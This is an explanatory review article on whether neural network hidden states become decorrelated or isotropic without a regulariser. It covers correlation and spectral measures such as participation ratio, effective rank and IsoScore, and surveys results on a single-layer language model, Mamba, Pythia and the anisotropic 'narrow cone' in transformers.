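# Do hidden states become decorrelated without a regulariser? Feature correlation and anisotropy in trained networks

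## What it means for a hidden state to be decorrelated or isotropic

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer represents the input as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, whose entries are its coordinates. A language model, which predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, has a hidden state for every token at each layer, usually with several hundred to several thousand coordinates. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows with the error of the predictions. The ordinary loss of a language model depends only on the predictions, so it does not specify how the coordinates of the hidden state should relate to one another.

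Correlation concerns whether the coordinates of a hidden state repeat each other, and isotropy concerns whether hidden states spread evenly over the available directions or crowd into a few. Both matter for how people can interpret a network's internals and for whether designers should add a loss term that reduces correlations. Published findings on both conflict, partly because of disagreement about how networks behave, but in good part because "decorrelated" and "isotropic" each refer to more than one property.

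### Mean, covariance, correlation and eigenvalues

Suppose someone runs N inputs through a trained network and writes down the hidden state at one layer each time. The result is a table with N rows, one per input, and d columns, one per coordinate. Write hᵢ for the i-th row and hᵢⱼ for its j-th entry. The mean vector is the average row:

μ = (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢ

It is a fixed offset that all the states share, and subtracting it from every row centres the table. The covariance of coordinates j and k is the average product of their deviations from the mean:

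Cⱼₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢⱼ − μⱼ)(hᵢₖ − μₖ)

These numbers form a d × d matrix C. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the single coordinates. An off-diagonal entry is positive when two coordinates tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Dividing out the scale of the two coordinates gives the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

rⱼₖ = Cⱼₖ / √(Cⱼⱼ Cₖₖ)

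A hidden state is decorrelated when all its off-diagonal correlations (those between different coordinates j and k) are near zero. With 1,000 coordinates there are 499,500 such pairs, so a study has to summarise them, for instance by their mean absolute value. The threshold for "near zero" depends on the sample size N, because a finite sample produces some correlation by chance.

The eigenvalues of C describe the same spread without reference to single coordinates. The N states form a cloud of points in d-dimensional space. The largest eigenvalue, λ₁, is the variance of the centred cloud along the direction in which it varies most. The second, λ₂, is the largest variance along any direction perpendicular to the first, and so on down to λ_d, with each direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. This procedure is principal component analysis (PCA), and the list of eigenvalues is the spectrum.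 The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the coordinates' variances. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020), a statistics tutorial, explains that perfectly correlated variables leave only one eigenvalue above zero, while uncorrelated variables of equal variance have equal eigenvalues.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

One property is low correlation between different coordinates. A stronger one is statistical independence, where the value of one coordinate carries no information about the value of another. A third is equal variance in all directions, where the covariance matrix C is a multiple of the identity matrix and all its eigenvalues are equal. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) defines isotropy this way. A fourth property is low average cosine similarity between randomly chosen pairs of states. The cosine similarity of two states is their dot product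 divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when both point the same way from the origin and 0 when they are at right angles.

Independence implies zero correlation, and so does equal variance in all directions. No other implication holds among the four properties, as examples with two coordinates show.

Let x follow a standard normal distribution and let y = x² − 1. Both have mean zero, so their covariance is the average of xy, which is the average of x³ minus the average of x. Both averages are zero by symmetry, so x and y are uncorrelated. Dividing y by √2 gives both coordinates a variance of 1, so the covariance matrix C becomes the identity and the pair is isotropic as well as decorrelated. The coordinates are still dependent, because x determines y and every point lies on a parabola.

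In the next example, two independent coordinates each have variance 1 and mean 10. They are uncorrelated and the cloud of points is perfectly round, but all the points lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, so their average cosine similarity is about 0.995. Subtracting the mean vector lowers it to zero without changing the shape of the cloud. Rudman and colleagues ran the same test in ten dimensions. They kept the covariance equal to the identity and raised the common mean from 0 to 20, and the cosine-based score moved from one end of its scale towards the other. They conclude that average cosine similarity does not measure isotropy.

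*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) introduces anisotropy as the concentration of states in a narrow cone, with high cosine similarity even between unrelated pieces of text. The cone has its tip at the origin, so the mean vector affects this kind of anisotropy. Covariance is computed after subtracting the mean, so a network can be strongly anisotropic in the cone sense and isotropic in the covariance sense. A claim about anisotropy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the mean was subtracted.

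Two independent normal coordinates with mean zero and variances 100 and 1 have zero correlation. Their average cosine is also zero, since every point is as likely as its mirror image through the origin. But 99% of the variance lies along one axis. This case matters most for what follows, because a wide hidden state can have almost no correlation between its coordinates and still vary mainly in a few directions if a few coordinates vary far more than the rest. A low average cosine does not guarantee low correlation either, since two zero-mean normal coordinates with a correlation of 0.8 also have an average cosine of zero.

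### Measures of how many directions a state uses

Several measures compress the spectrum into one number. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σₖ λₖ)² / Σₖ λₖ²

It equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and d when the variance is equal in all d directions. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) applies it in this form to a network's centred activations.

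The stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, Σₖ λₖ / λ₁. The effective rank comes from Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007). They take the singular values of a matrix (the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions), divide them by their sum to get proportions pₖ, and define

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

The expression in the brackets is the Shannon entropy of the proportions, which is largest when they are all equal. The motivating example is a pair of highly correlated normal variables. Their covariance matrix has an ordinary rank of 2, but almost all the variance lies along one line, so the effective rank is only slightly above 1.

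Effective rank can be computed from either the covariance matrix or the centred table of states. The singular values of the covariance matrix are its eigenvalues λₖ. Those of the centred table are proportional to √λₖ, which are less uneven, so they give a higher effective rank. The RankMe measure, which *RankMe* (2022) proposed for judging trained image networks without labels, uses the singular values of the table of states.

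IsoScore, from Rudman and colleagues, starts from the same eigenvalues. It scales the list so that its Euclidean length is √d, takes the distance to a list of d ones, and divides by the largest distance possible, √(2(d − √d)). The result is a defect δ between 0 and 1. A last step turns the defect into a score that is 1 for an isotropic cloud and 0 for a line:

IsoScore = ((d − δ²(d − √d))² − d) / (d(d − 1))

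IsoScore is the participation ratio (PR) rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Bernas and colleagues show that the formula for a later variant, IsoScore*, simplifies to (PR − 1)/(d − 1), and *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) proves that IsoScore* equals IsoScore when both use the plain sample covariance. A state can therefore have a low score and still vary in many directions. For example, a state with 1,000 coordinates and a participation ratio of 100 scores about 0.1.

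A four-coordinate state whose covariance matrix has eigenvalues (4, 1, 1, 0) shows how much the measures differ on the same data. The total variance is 6, and the sum of the squared eigenvalues is 18.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 6 / 4 | 1.5 |
| Participation ratio | 36 / 18 | 2 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | proportions 2/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0 | 2.38 |
| Effective rank, from singular values (as in RankMe) | proportions 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 2.83 |
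| IsoScore | (2 − 1) / 3 | 0.33 |

The order in the first four rows reflects how each measure weights the eigenvalues. Stable rank divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the largest one, so one dominant direction lowers it sharply. Effective rank gives more weight to the many small eigenvalues in the tail of the spectrum. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) cites this as the reason effective rank and the participation ratio can differ in size. The gap can be very large for a wide network with a long tail, so comparing two studies only works if both use the same measure.

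Measures with the same name may be defined differently. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) describes IsoScore using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the normalised eigenvalues and a uniform distribution. This divergence equals ln d minus the logarithm of the effective rank, so it tracks the effective rank rather than the participation ratio.

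Centring is a more serious source of confusion. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) define stable rank as the sum of the squared entries in the table of states, divided by the square of the table's largest singular value. Their formula does not subtract the mean. Suppose the states in the example above also share an offset of length 10 along the fourth direction, where they have no variance. Without centring, the offset adds an eigenvalue of 100. The participation ratio falls from 2 to 1.12 and the stable rank from 1.5 to 1.06, though the spread around the mean has not changed.

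One can also compute the spectrum from the correlation matrix, which amounts to first rescaling every coordinate to variance 1. Del Giudice notes that the effective dimension of a correlation matrix is at its maximum whenever the variables are uncorrelated, whereas a covariance matrix reaches the maximum only if the variances are also equal. The cigar with variances 100 and 1 has a participation ratio of 1.02 when computed from its covariance matrix and 2 when computed from its correlation matrix. He also warns against reading these numbers as the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. For example, the parabola has variances 1 and 2 and a participation ratio of 1.8, even though a single number is enough to locate any point on it.

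### What changes when the axes turn

A rotation gives the same cloud of points a new set of perpendicular axes. It doesn't change the variance along any given direction in space, so the spectrum and every measure in the table stay the same. It also preserves lengths and angles measured from the origin, and therefore average cosine similarity, but it can change the correlations between coordinates.

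Rudman and colleagues give an example with two coordinates of variance 1 and correlation 0.8, whose covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2. They rotated the point cloud by 120 and 240 degrees, and then aligned it with its principal directions by PCA. IsoScore was 0.216 in all four positions, close to the 0.22 given by the closed formula. The correlation changes from 0.8 to about −0.55 after either rotation, and to zero after PCA. Rotation can also make independent coordinates dependent. Two independent coordinates that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees stands it on its corner, so when one coordinate is at its extreme the other must be zero, although their correlation is still zero.

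Any cloud of hidden states has orthogonal axes in which its coordinates are uncorrelated, but only an isotropic cloud is uncorrelated in every set of orthogonal axes. Low off-diagonal correlation therefore depends on both the cloud and the axes. It is informative about a network only to the extent that the architecture or training procedure treats the network's own coordinates differently from other directions, in which case researchers speak of a privileged basis. Rotation alone cannot make an anisotropic cloud isotropic, but whitening can. It multiplies the centred states by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix C, which shrinks the wide directions and stretches the narrow ones until the covariance is the identity.

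A score that does not depend on the choice of axes cannot show which directions cause an imbalance. Bernas and colleagues point out that two point clouds with equal eigenvalues have the same IsoScore* even if their variance lies along entirely different directions.

### With and without a regulariser

An explicit regulariser is a term that a designer adds to the loss in order to impose a property. A simple decorrelation penalty replaces the loss L by

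L + β Σ rⱼₖ²  (summed over all pairs with j ≠ k)

where the positive number β sets how much prediction error the training may accept in exchange for lower correlation. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* acts on isotropy instead, through IsoScore*, which blends the covariance of a small batch of states with that of a larger sample to get a steadier estimate.

Without such a term, other parts of training could still change the correlations, though none of them sets a target for correlation. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step. It is a borderline case, since many textbooks class it as a regulariser, but it imposes small weights rather than low correlation. Dropout sets randomly chosen coordinates to zero during training, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Normalisation layers rescale each state to a standard size. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients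 into weight changes, may also matter. The widely used Adam family keeps a separate step size for every weight, so it treats the network's own axes differently from rotated ones.

Wang (2026) trains the model in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* with no auxiliary objective, but uses the AdamW optimiser, a weight decay of 0.1 and RMSNorm, a normalisation layer that divides a state by its root-mean-square value. "Without a regulariser" can only mean here that the loss has no term for correlation or spread.

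Wang's measurements support the view that ordinary training of this kind already produces hidden states whose coordinates are almost uncorrelated and whose variance is spread over many directions. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) supports the opposite view for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, that ordinary training produces states dominated by a few directions.

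## The view that near-decorrelated states arise without a penalty

The most direct evidence for this view comes from Wang's single-layer language model. Most of its computation relies on one state vector, so the correlations are easy to compute and interpret. In most language models, researchers have to choose which layer's hidden state to measure.

### A language model with one state vector

Wang calls the design a Grounded Prediction Network. A transformer passes each token through a stack of different layers. The Grounded Prediction Network has a single layer, which it applies once per token to a vector s that it carries from token to token. At each step the network starts by merging the new token x into the state:

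s′ = gate₁(s) ⊙ s + W e(x)

Here e(x) is the vector for the token, W is a learned matrix, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each coordinate survives. The network then turns the merged state into a forecast:

s_next = gate₂(s′) ⊙ s′ + FFN(s′) + M(s′)

FFN is an ordinary feed-forward network, and M(s′) is what the network reads from a matrix memory, a larger store whose contents decay over time. A linear layer converts s_next into probabilities for the next token, and s_next becomes s in the following step.

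The gates scale each coordinate separately, so the same computation would not work on rotated axes. The model's own coordinates are therefore a privileged basis, and low correlation between them is informative.

The single-layer network has 130 million parameters and reaches a perplexity of 18.06 on held-out web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A 12-layer transformer of the same size reaches 16.05, and a 10-layer Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, reaches 15.34. The single-layer network is therefore a working language model, though weaker than the other two. The gap is wider on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from its context. The single-layer network gets 14.6% accuracy, and the transformer gets 22.3%.

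Wang measured the state of the trained network on held-out text, using about 16,000 states for the principal components.

| Property of the 2,496-coordinate state | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute off-diagonal correlation | 0.027 |
| Largest off-diagonal correlation | 0.61 |
| Standard deviation of single coordinates | 1.05 to 11.3 |
| Components needed for 90% of the variance | 1,131 |
| Components needed for 99% of the variance | 2,099 |
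| Participation ratio | 398 |
| Stable rank | about 40 |
| Typical length of a state | about 132 |
| Length of the mean vector | about 107 |

On average, two coordinates have almost no linear relation. No coordinate is dead (stuck at a constant value), and the variance is spread over hundreds of directions. No term in the loss rewards these properties.

The variance is still spread far from evenly across directions. A participation ratio of 398 is 16% of the maximum, which corresponds to an IsoScore of about 0.16. A stable rank of 40 means that the direction with the most variance holds 2.5% of the total, about 60 times its share in an isotropic cloud. With 3.1 million pairs of coordinates, there can also be a good deal of shared structure even if the average correlation is low. Wang's plot of the correlations samples 300 coordinates, or about 45,000 pairs. If the maximum correlation of 0.61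 comes from the same sample, some of the remaining pairs may exceed it.

Wang gives the length of the mean vector as 58% of the typical length of a state, but the lengths themselves, 107 and 132, give 81%. The 58% may refer to the part of the state that varies, since removing an offset of length 107 from a vector of length 132 leaves √(132² − 107²) ≈ 77, which is 59% of 132. Either way, the mean vector makes up most of each state.

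This offset dominates any measurement from the origin. The average cosine between two states from the same text levels off near 0.65, even when they are 1,500 tokens apart. The squared ratio (107/132)² is 0.66, so the mean vector alone can account for the plateau. After Wang subtracted each sequence's mean, the cosine was 0.31 for neighbouring tokens and about zero at a distance of 256. So the same network is strongly anisotropic in the cone sense and nearly decorrelated around its mean. The stable rank of 40 must refer to centred states, because the offset would push the uncentred value below 1.6.

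The offset seems to work as a default guess for when the context offers little help. When Wang passed the mean vector through the output layer, the most probable tokens were a comma and common words such as "and" and "the". A separate bias in the output layer could do the same job, so Wang added one to a smaller model of 50 million parameters, but the length of the mean vector fell by only 6%.

These results all come from one training run of one small network. Wang did not train single-layer versions of other architectures, so the low correlations might come from the unusual design, from the wide state (the comparison models have 768 coordinates) or from language modelling in general. Wang calls the analysis descriptive because it does not test how removing the mean vector affects the predictions. The amount of training is also uncertain, because the stated batch size, sequence length and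 number of steps multiply to about 2.6 billion tokens, while the list of limitations mentions about 20 billion.

### State-space models compared with transformers

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz offer evidence from larger and more conventional models. They compare transformers with state-space models. In a transformer, attention lets each token draw directly on all earlier tokens. A state-space model such as Mamba has no attention and compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, which it updates at every token. The hidden state they measure in both is the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output.

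In their main comparison, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz paired two state-space models with transformers of similar size: Mamba-1.4B with Pythia-1.4B, and FalconMamba-7B with Falcon-7B. They ran 1,500 educational web texts through each model, collected about 500,000 states per layer, and computed RankMe, IsoScore and the share of variance along the first principal component. The state-space models had a higher RankMe than the transformers at all but the final layers. The transformers had much lower IsoScores, and their first component held much more of the variance. The transformers Llama 3 and Qwen2 showed the same pattern. Five fresh samples of text changed the scores of Mamba-1.4B and Pythia-1.4B by about 1% at most, so sampling error is not a concern here.

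These results support the view in a different way from Wang's, by showing that some networks spread their variance fairly evenly without a penalty. However, the study does not report off-diagonal correlations, and none of its three measures can substitute for them.

Jamba2 alternates Mamba layers with transformer layers, so the two types can be compared inside one network. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz report in a figure caption that the first component's share rises at each attention block and then declines over the following Mamba layers. RankMe also falls at the attention layers. Both changes fit their argument that attention concentrates the states.

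They write that IsoScore increases at the attention layers, but a higher IsoScore means a more even spread of variance, and the abstract and introduction both describe a shift towards anisotropy. IsoScore and the first component's share can rise together if the rest of the variance becomes much more even, but a slip in the wording seems more likely. The case from Jamba2 is therefore best based on RankMe and the first component alone. A transformer block also contains a feed-forward network, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of attention from that of the rest of the block.

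### Does an even spread hold more information?

The state-space models use more directions, so they might store more in each state. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested this with autoencoders, small networks that compress a vector to r numbers and then rebuild it. They trained one for each layer and each value of r. They then replaced a single token's state with its rebuilt version and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed.

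Mamba and Pythia lost accuracy at similar rates as the bottleneck narrowed, except at Mamba's last layer, which was much more sensitive. With that layer excluded, the correlation between the two models' layer-by-layer accuracy losses was 0.86 at r = 64 and 0.91 at r = 512. A stricter coefficient, which also penalises differences in the size of the losses, rose from 0.64 to 0.83. The two curves therefore have much the same shape, but the study's phrase "tightly matched" is too strong for the narrow bottlenecks.

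Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also tested factual information. They took sentences that express relations, such as a person's occupation or a country's official language, and trained linear probes (simple classifiers fitted to a trained network's states) to identify the object of the relation from the hidden state. When the probes could use only r directions, their accuracy was about the same for Pythia and Mamba. Removing the top principal components, or keeping only those, also had similar effects on both. If the dominant direction in Pythia held most of the factual information, removing it should have reduced accuracy far more for Pythia than for Mamba.

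The two architectures also represent mostly the same tokens as similar. Across 10,000 tokens, a token's ten nearest neighbours in one model overlapped heavily with its ten nearest neighbours in the other at matching depths. These tests suggest that the extra directions in Mamba's residual stream hold little extra usable information. Variance can be spread evenly across many directions even when far fewer directions matter for the output.

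The study provides less evidence on how the even spread arises, because it had intermediate checkpoints only for Pythia. In those models, IsoScore and the first component's share moved steadily towards their final values and settled after about 25% of training, while RankMe rose and then fell. Without checkpoints for the Mamba models, we can't tell whether they became more isotropic during training or started out isotropic and stayed that way.

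### Later Mamba models and the recurrent memory

The result for Mamba cannot be assumed to hold for its successors. Wang and Reid (2026) examined the middle layers of several recurrent models in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*. In Mamba-2, a single coordinate out of 2,560 accounted for 85% of the squared length of the residual stream on average, and in Mamba-3 the figure was 94%. The largest coordinate accounted for about 20% in both the original Mamba and Nemotron-3.5, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers and attention.

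These large coordinates affect the models' outputs. When Wang and Reid removed the dominant coordinate, all 37 answers that Mamba-2 had got right changed. But squared length includes the mean vector, so a coordinate with a large and almost constant value would dominate the squared length while barely affecting the covariance. These figures therefore do not show that Mamba-2 would have a low IsoScore. They do make it unsafe to assume that networks without attention generally use the residual stream evenly.

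The result also depends on which hidden state is measured, because Mamba's recurrent memory is very different from its residual stream. Shang, Cao and Han (2026), in *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, studied this memory in five Mamba-2 models with 130 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Each layer's memory is divided into parts called heads. In the typical head, one direction held 87% to 93% of the squared size, and the participation ratio was between 1.16 and 1.33. That direction lay close to the average of what the layer writes into its memory, so much of the concentration probably comes from a shared offset. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, found a more extreme case in a small version of the original Mamba, where the memories of unrelated sentences had an average cosine of 0.9999.

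In Wang's single-layer model, one vector both carries information forward and produces the prediction. Mamba divides these functions between its recurrent memory and its residual stream. The evidence for an even spread concerns only the residual stream.

### The large Pythia models

Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, argued that the Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters do not crowd their hidden states into a narrow cone. Many researchers had come to assume that all transformer language models do. Two years later, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used Pythia as the anisotropic side of their main comparison.

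Their first measure was the average cosine between the states of different tokens. Comparing every pair directly would be far too slow for a large dataset, so they used a shortcut. If û₁, …, ûₙ are the states after rescaling to length 1, then

average cosine = (‖Σᵢ ûᵢ‖² − n) / (n² − n)

Computing the average cosine requires only the sum of the rescaled states, so the calculation could cover hundreds of millions of sentences from Pythia's own training data. At the output of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the average cosine was 0.14, so two random states are close to perpendicular. States of the same token in different contexts had an average cosine of 0.50.

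The middle layers of the large Pythia models are a problem for the claim. In the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models, the average cosine was high in those layers and dropped sharply only at the last transformer layer and the final normalisation. These models are therefore isotropic in the cone sense at their output, but not in their middle layers.

The other main measure concerns weights rather than hidden states. A language model has an unembedding matrix, which contains one vector wᵢ for each token in the vocabulary and converts the last hidden state into a score for each token. For a direction c, the partition function is

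Z(c) = Σᵢ exp(c · wᵢ)

If the vectors spread evenly around the origin, Z(c) is about the same in every direction. Machina and Mercer divided the smallest value of Z(c) by the largest over a standard set of directions, so a score of 1 means perfect isotropy. The large Pythia models scored between 0.73 and 0.82, whereas the best score in earlier work was 0.52. After mean subtraction, the Pythia models' scores came close to 1.

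Machina and Mercer traced part of the effect to the final Layer Norm, which standardises a state, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale g and adds a learned offset b. Every state receives the same b, so a large offset makes all states point in similar directions. In the large Pythia models, b stayed small relative to g, although the loss had no term to keep it small. It did not stay small in the two smallest models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, which ended up anisotropic.

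The suggested reason is that Pythia has untied embeddings, meaning it learns separate matrices for turning tokens into vectors at the input and scoring tokens at the output. Many language models use one matrix for both. The evidence is weak. The two smallest Pythia models also have untied embeddings and were among the least isotropic that Machina and Mercer measured. GPT-NeoX-20B, which is untied and has a similar architecture and training data, was clearly less isotropic than the large Pythia models. Machina and Mercer also mention a later untied model with poor isotropy, though it lacks the final Layer Norm. They acknowledge that a proper test would train otherwise identical models with and without tied embeddings, which they did not do.

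Ben-Artzy and Schwartz cite Machina and Mercer and accept that Pythia is less anisotropic than some other transformers, but still find it much more anisotropic than Mamba. The two results are compatible because the measures capture different things. Average cosine reflects a direction that all states share, while IsoScore and the first principal component's share of the variance reflect uneven variance around the mean. Machina and Mercer's strongest results also come from the output end of the network, while Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compare whole stacks of layers.

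Machina and Mercer's result therefore refutes the claim that every transformer's hidden states end up in a narrow cone, but it is not evidence that transformers have evenly spread or decorrelated states.

### What layers do before any training

Neither Wang nor Ben-Artzy and Schwartz report how evenly spread their networks' hidden states were before training. This matters because a wide layer with random weights already has weakly correlated outputs.

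Huang (2018), in *Mechanisms of dimensionality reduction and decorrelation in deep neural networks*, used mean-field theory to work out how correlations between coordinates change as an input passes through layers with random weights. Mean-field theory is a technique from physics that replaces the details of a very large system with averages. Each layer in the model has d coordinates. The weights are independent normal variables with variance g/d, and every output passes through tanh, which squashes it into the range from −1 to 1. The input coordinates have variance 1 and are weakly correlated.

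Let S₀ be the average squared covariance between different input coordinates, and S₁ the same quantity after one layer. For a wide network,

d·S₁ ≈ a(d·S₀ + 1), where a = g²κ²

and κ is the average squared slope of tanh at the points where the coordinates operate. The "+1" appears because all outputs are mixtures of the same inputs. Two outputs are therefore slightly related even if the inputs are independent. If a is less than 1, there is a balance point at

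d·S = a / (1 − a)

Inputs with stronger covariances than this leave the layer with weaker ones, and inputs with weaker covariances leave it with stronger ones.

The participation ratio falls in both cases. As a fraction of the width, it is 1/(d·S₀ + 1) before the layer and 1/(d·S₀ + 1 + υ) after it, where υ is at least 1. For example, when a = 0.5, the balance point is 1. If the input has d·S₀ = 3, then d·S₁ is 2 after one layer. The covariances have weakened, but the participation ratio has dropped from 25% of the width to 20% or less.

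In this sense random layers can lower correlation and dimension together, but decorrelation in Huang's theory means a fall in covariance, and the layer also shrinks the variances of the coordinates. Their average after the first layer is gκ, whose square is a. Dividing S₁ by a gives the average squared Pearson correlation, which is S₀ + 1/d, slightly higher than before the layer. Within this approximation, the off-diagonal correlation defined earlier therefore rises. In the example, d times the average squared covariance falls from 3 to 2, while d times the average squared correlation rises from 3 to 4.

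The theory is more useful as a baseline. It puts typical correlations on the order of 1/√d, which is 0.02 for Wang's 2,496 coordinates, and the measured 0.027 is of the same order. The match could be a coincidence, since the theory does not describe a trained recurrent network with gates. But it means that we can't attribute the low correlations in Wang's model to training without measuring the same model at random weights.

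Huang also trained deep belief networks, an older kind of network that learns one layer at a time without labels, on 60,000 artificial examples. The covariances dropped at the first layer and then stayed low, while the participation ratio fell with depth. During training, the participation ratio first rose and then declined, much as RankMe did in Pythia. Training used weight decay but no decorrelation penalty. The pattern can therefore survive training, but these networks and their data are too simple to show that it usually does.

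Real training also makes weights depend on one another, which the original theory leaves out. Zhou and Huang (2020), in *Weakly-correlated synapses promote dimension reduction in deep neural networks*, added a weak correlation between the weights that different coordinates place on the same input. This correlation must shrink in proportion to 1/√d for the theory to stay consistent in wide layers. Even then, it adds a positive term to the equation for covariance, which raises the balance point. Covariances therefore fall more slowly with depth, and the participation ratio ends up lower than with independent weights. The dimension can rise briefly in the early layers if the correlations there are strong. Simulations with 200 coordinates per layer agreed closely with the equations.

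This extension gives no reason to expect training to push correlations below their level at random weights, and dependence between weights pushes them up. Evidence that training itself decorrelates hidden states has to come from experiments, such as the 2015 experiments in which correlations fell with more training data and with dropout.

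## The view that training makes representations anisotropic

Many researchers think instead that ordinary training crowds hidden states into a few directions. Their evidence comes from models of text, speech, images and DNA, and covers more networks than the evidence for near-decorrelation. Most of it concerns the narrow cone, which depends on the mean vector. Fewer studies subtract the mean first, but their results are harder to reconcile with evenly spread states.

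### The narrow cone in early language models

Later work usually traces the observation to *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), which studied three early language models. ELMo is a two-layer recurrent network, and the versions of BERT and GPT-2 in the study are 12-layer transformers. For every layer, Ethayarajh sampled 1,000 word occurrences from different sentences and averaged the cosine similarity between pairs of their hidden states.

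In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between the states of unrelated words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer, where the states were nearly parallel. ELMo's input layer, which builds each word's vector from its letters and ignores the context, was the only layer in the three models that was not anisotropic. Anisotropy generally increased with depth, though BERT's second-to-last layer was more anisotropic than its last.

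The cone makes raw cosines misleading unless they are compared with the cosine between random words. An average cosine of 0.95 between a word's states in different contexts seems to show that its representation barely changes, but if two random words have a cosine of 0.99, the word's states are less similar to each other than random words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average from every similarity score. After this correction, words from the same sentence were no more similar in GPT-2 than words picked at random.

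Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy is inherent to putting words in context, or at least a by-product of it. But the study compared layers only within trained models, not with untrained versions, so it could not determine how much of the anisotropy comes from training.

### Characters, speech and images

One explanation for anisotropy was that the usual training loss pushes the vectors of rare words in a common direction. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested models that read characters or bytes: CharacterBERT, two versions of CANINE, MANTa-LM and ByT5. All had a clearly raised average cosine in at least one layer. CharacterBERT and one version of CANINE still predict words or word pieces, so rare items could affect them through the loss. But the models that also predict characters or bytes seemed even more anisotropic,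 and ByT5's decoder had extremely high cosines.

The speech models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper had an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. For comparison, cosines between random directions in 768 dimensions average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025) found the same in XLSR-53, a wav2vec model trained on 53 languages, in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*. They report an anisotropy score of 0.46 for Spanish recordings. Their formula defines the score as one minus the average cosine similarity, but they interpret high scores as anisotropic, which would only be correct if the score were the average cosine itself. The average cosine is therefore either 0.46 or 0.54, and both are far above zero. The representations of two moments from the same recording were about as similar as those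 of two moments from different recordings.

Image models gave mixed results. Among four vision transformers, Godey and colleagues found raised cosines in BEiT and DeiT, but ViT had low cosines in every layer and MiT was close to isotropic. They also tested five networks based on convolution, an operation that combines neighbouring parts of an image. Only ResNet-50 was anisotropic, and it became less so in deeper layers. Some of these networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts each coordinate's average and so removes a shared offset. This can't fully explain the convolutional networks' low anisotropy, because ConvNeXt is isotropic without it.

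Attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for a cone, which is a problem for the word "inherent" in the paper's title. ViT and MiT use attention and have little or no cone. So does CvT, which is in the convolutional group but is a vision transformer with added convolutions. ELMo, a recurrent network, has a cone, and Wagh and Singh found an extreme one in Mamba's recurrent memory, which doesn't involve attention either. Attention could still make a cone more likely, which would fit the contrast between transformers and convolutional networks.

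### How a shared offset can sharpen attention

Godey and colleagues propose that anisotropy helps attention to be sharp, meaning that a token draws most of its information from a few other tokens. An attention head computes a query qᵢ and a key kⱼ from the hidden states xᵢ and xⱼ of two tokens:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ + b_Q,  kⱼ = W_K xⱼ + b_K

The score of token j for token i is qᵢ · kⱼ divided by a constant. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

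Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a shared offset μ and an individual deviation. The average query is then q̄ = W_Q μ + b_Q, and the average key is k̄ = W_K μ + b_K. If Δqᵢ and Δkⱼ are the deviations from these averages, the product splits into four terms:

qᵢ · kⱼ = q̄ · k̄ + Δqᵢ · k̄ + q̄ · Δkⱼ + Δqᵢ · Δkⱼ

As the offset grows, the first term grows roughly with its square and the next two in proportion to it. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores that one query gives to different tokens, so the first two terms, which are the same for every token j, cancel out. The offset can therefore sharpen attention only through the third term, q̄ · Δkⱼ, which magnifies the differences between keys. Since q̄ is the same for all queries, this term shifts their attention towards the same tokens.

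For example, if attention is split between two tokens whose scores differ by 0.5, they receive 62% and 38% of the weight. If a larger offset raises the difference to 2, they receive 88% and 12%. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the weights.

Godey and colleagues tested the effect on a single transformer block with random weights, initialised like a BERT block. They fed it random sequences of 512 tokens and added the same randomly directed vector to every token, increasing the vector's length. Queries and keys grew longer, and the attention scores as a whole moved away from zero, upwards or downwards depending on the random draw. The largest attention weights grew and the smallest shrank, so attention became sharper, but only weakly for small offsets. The block's outputs were also slightly more similar to each other than its inputs, whatever the offset's length, so even an untrained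 block adds a little anisotropy.

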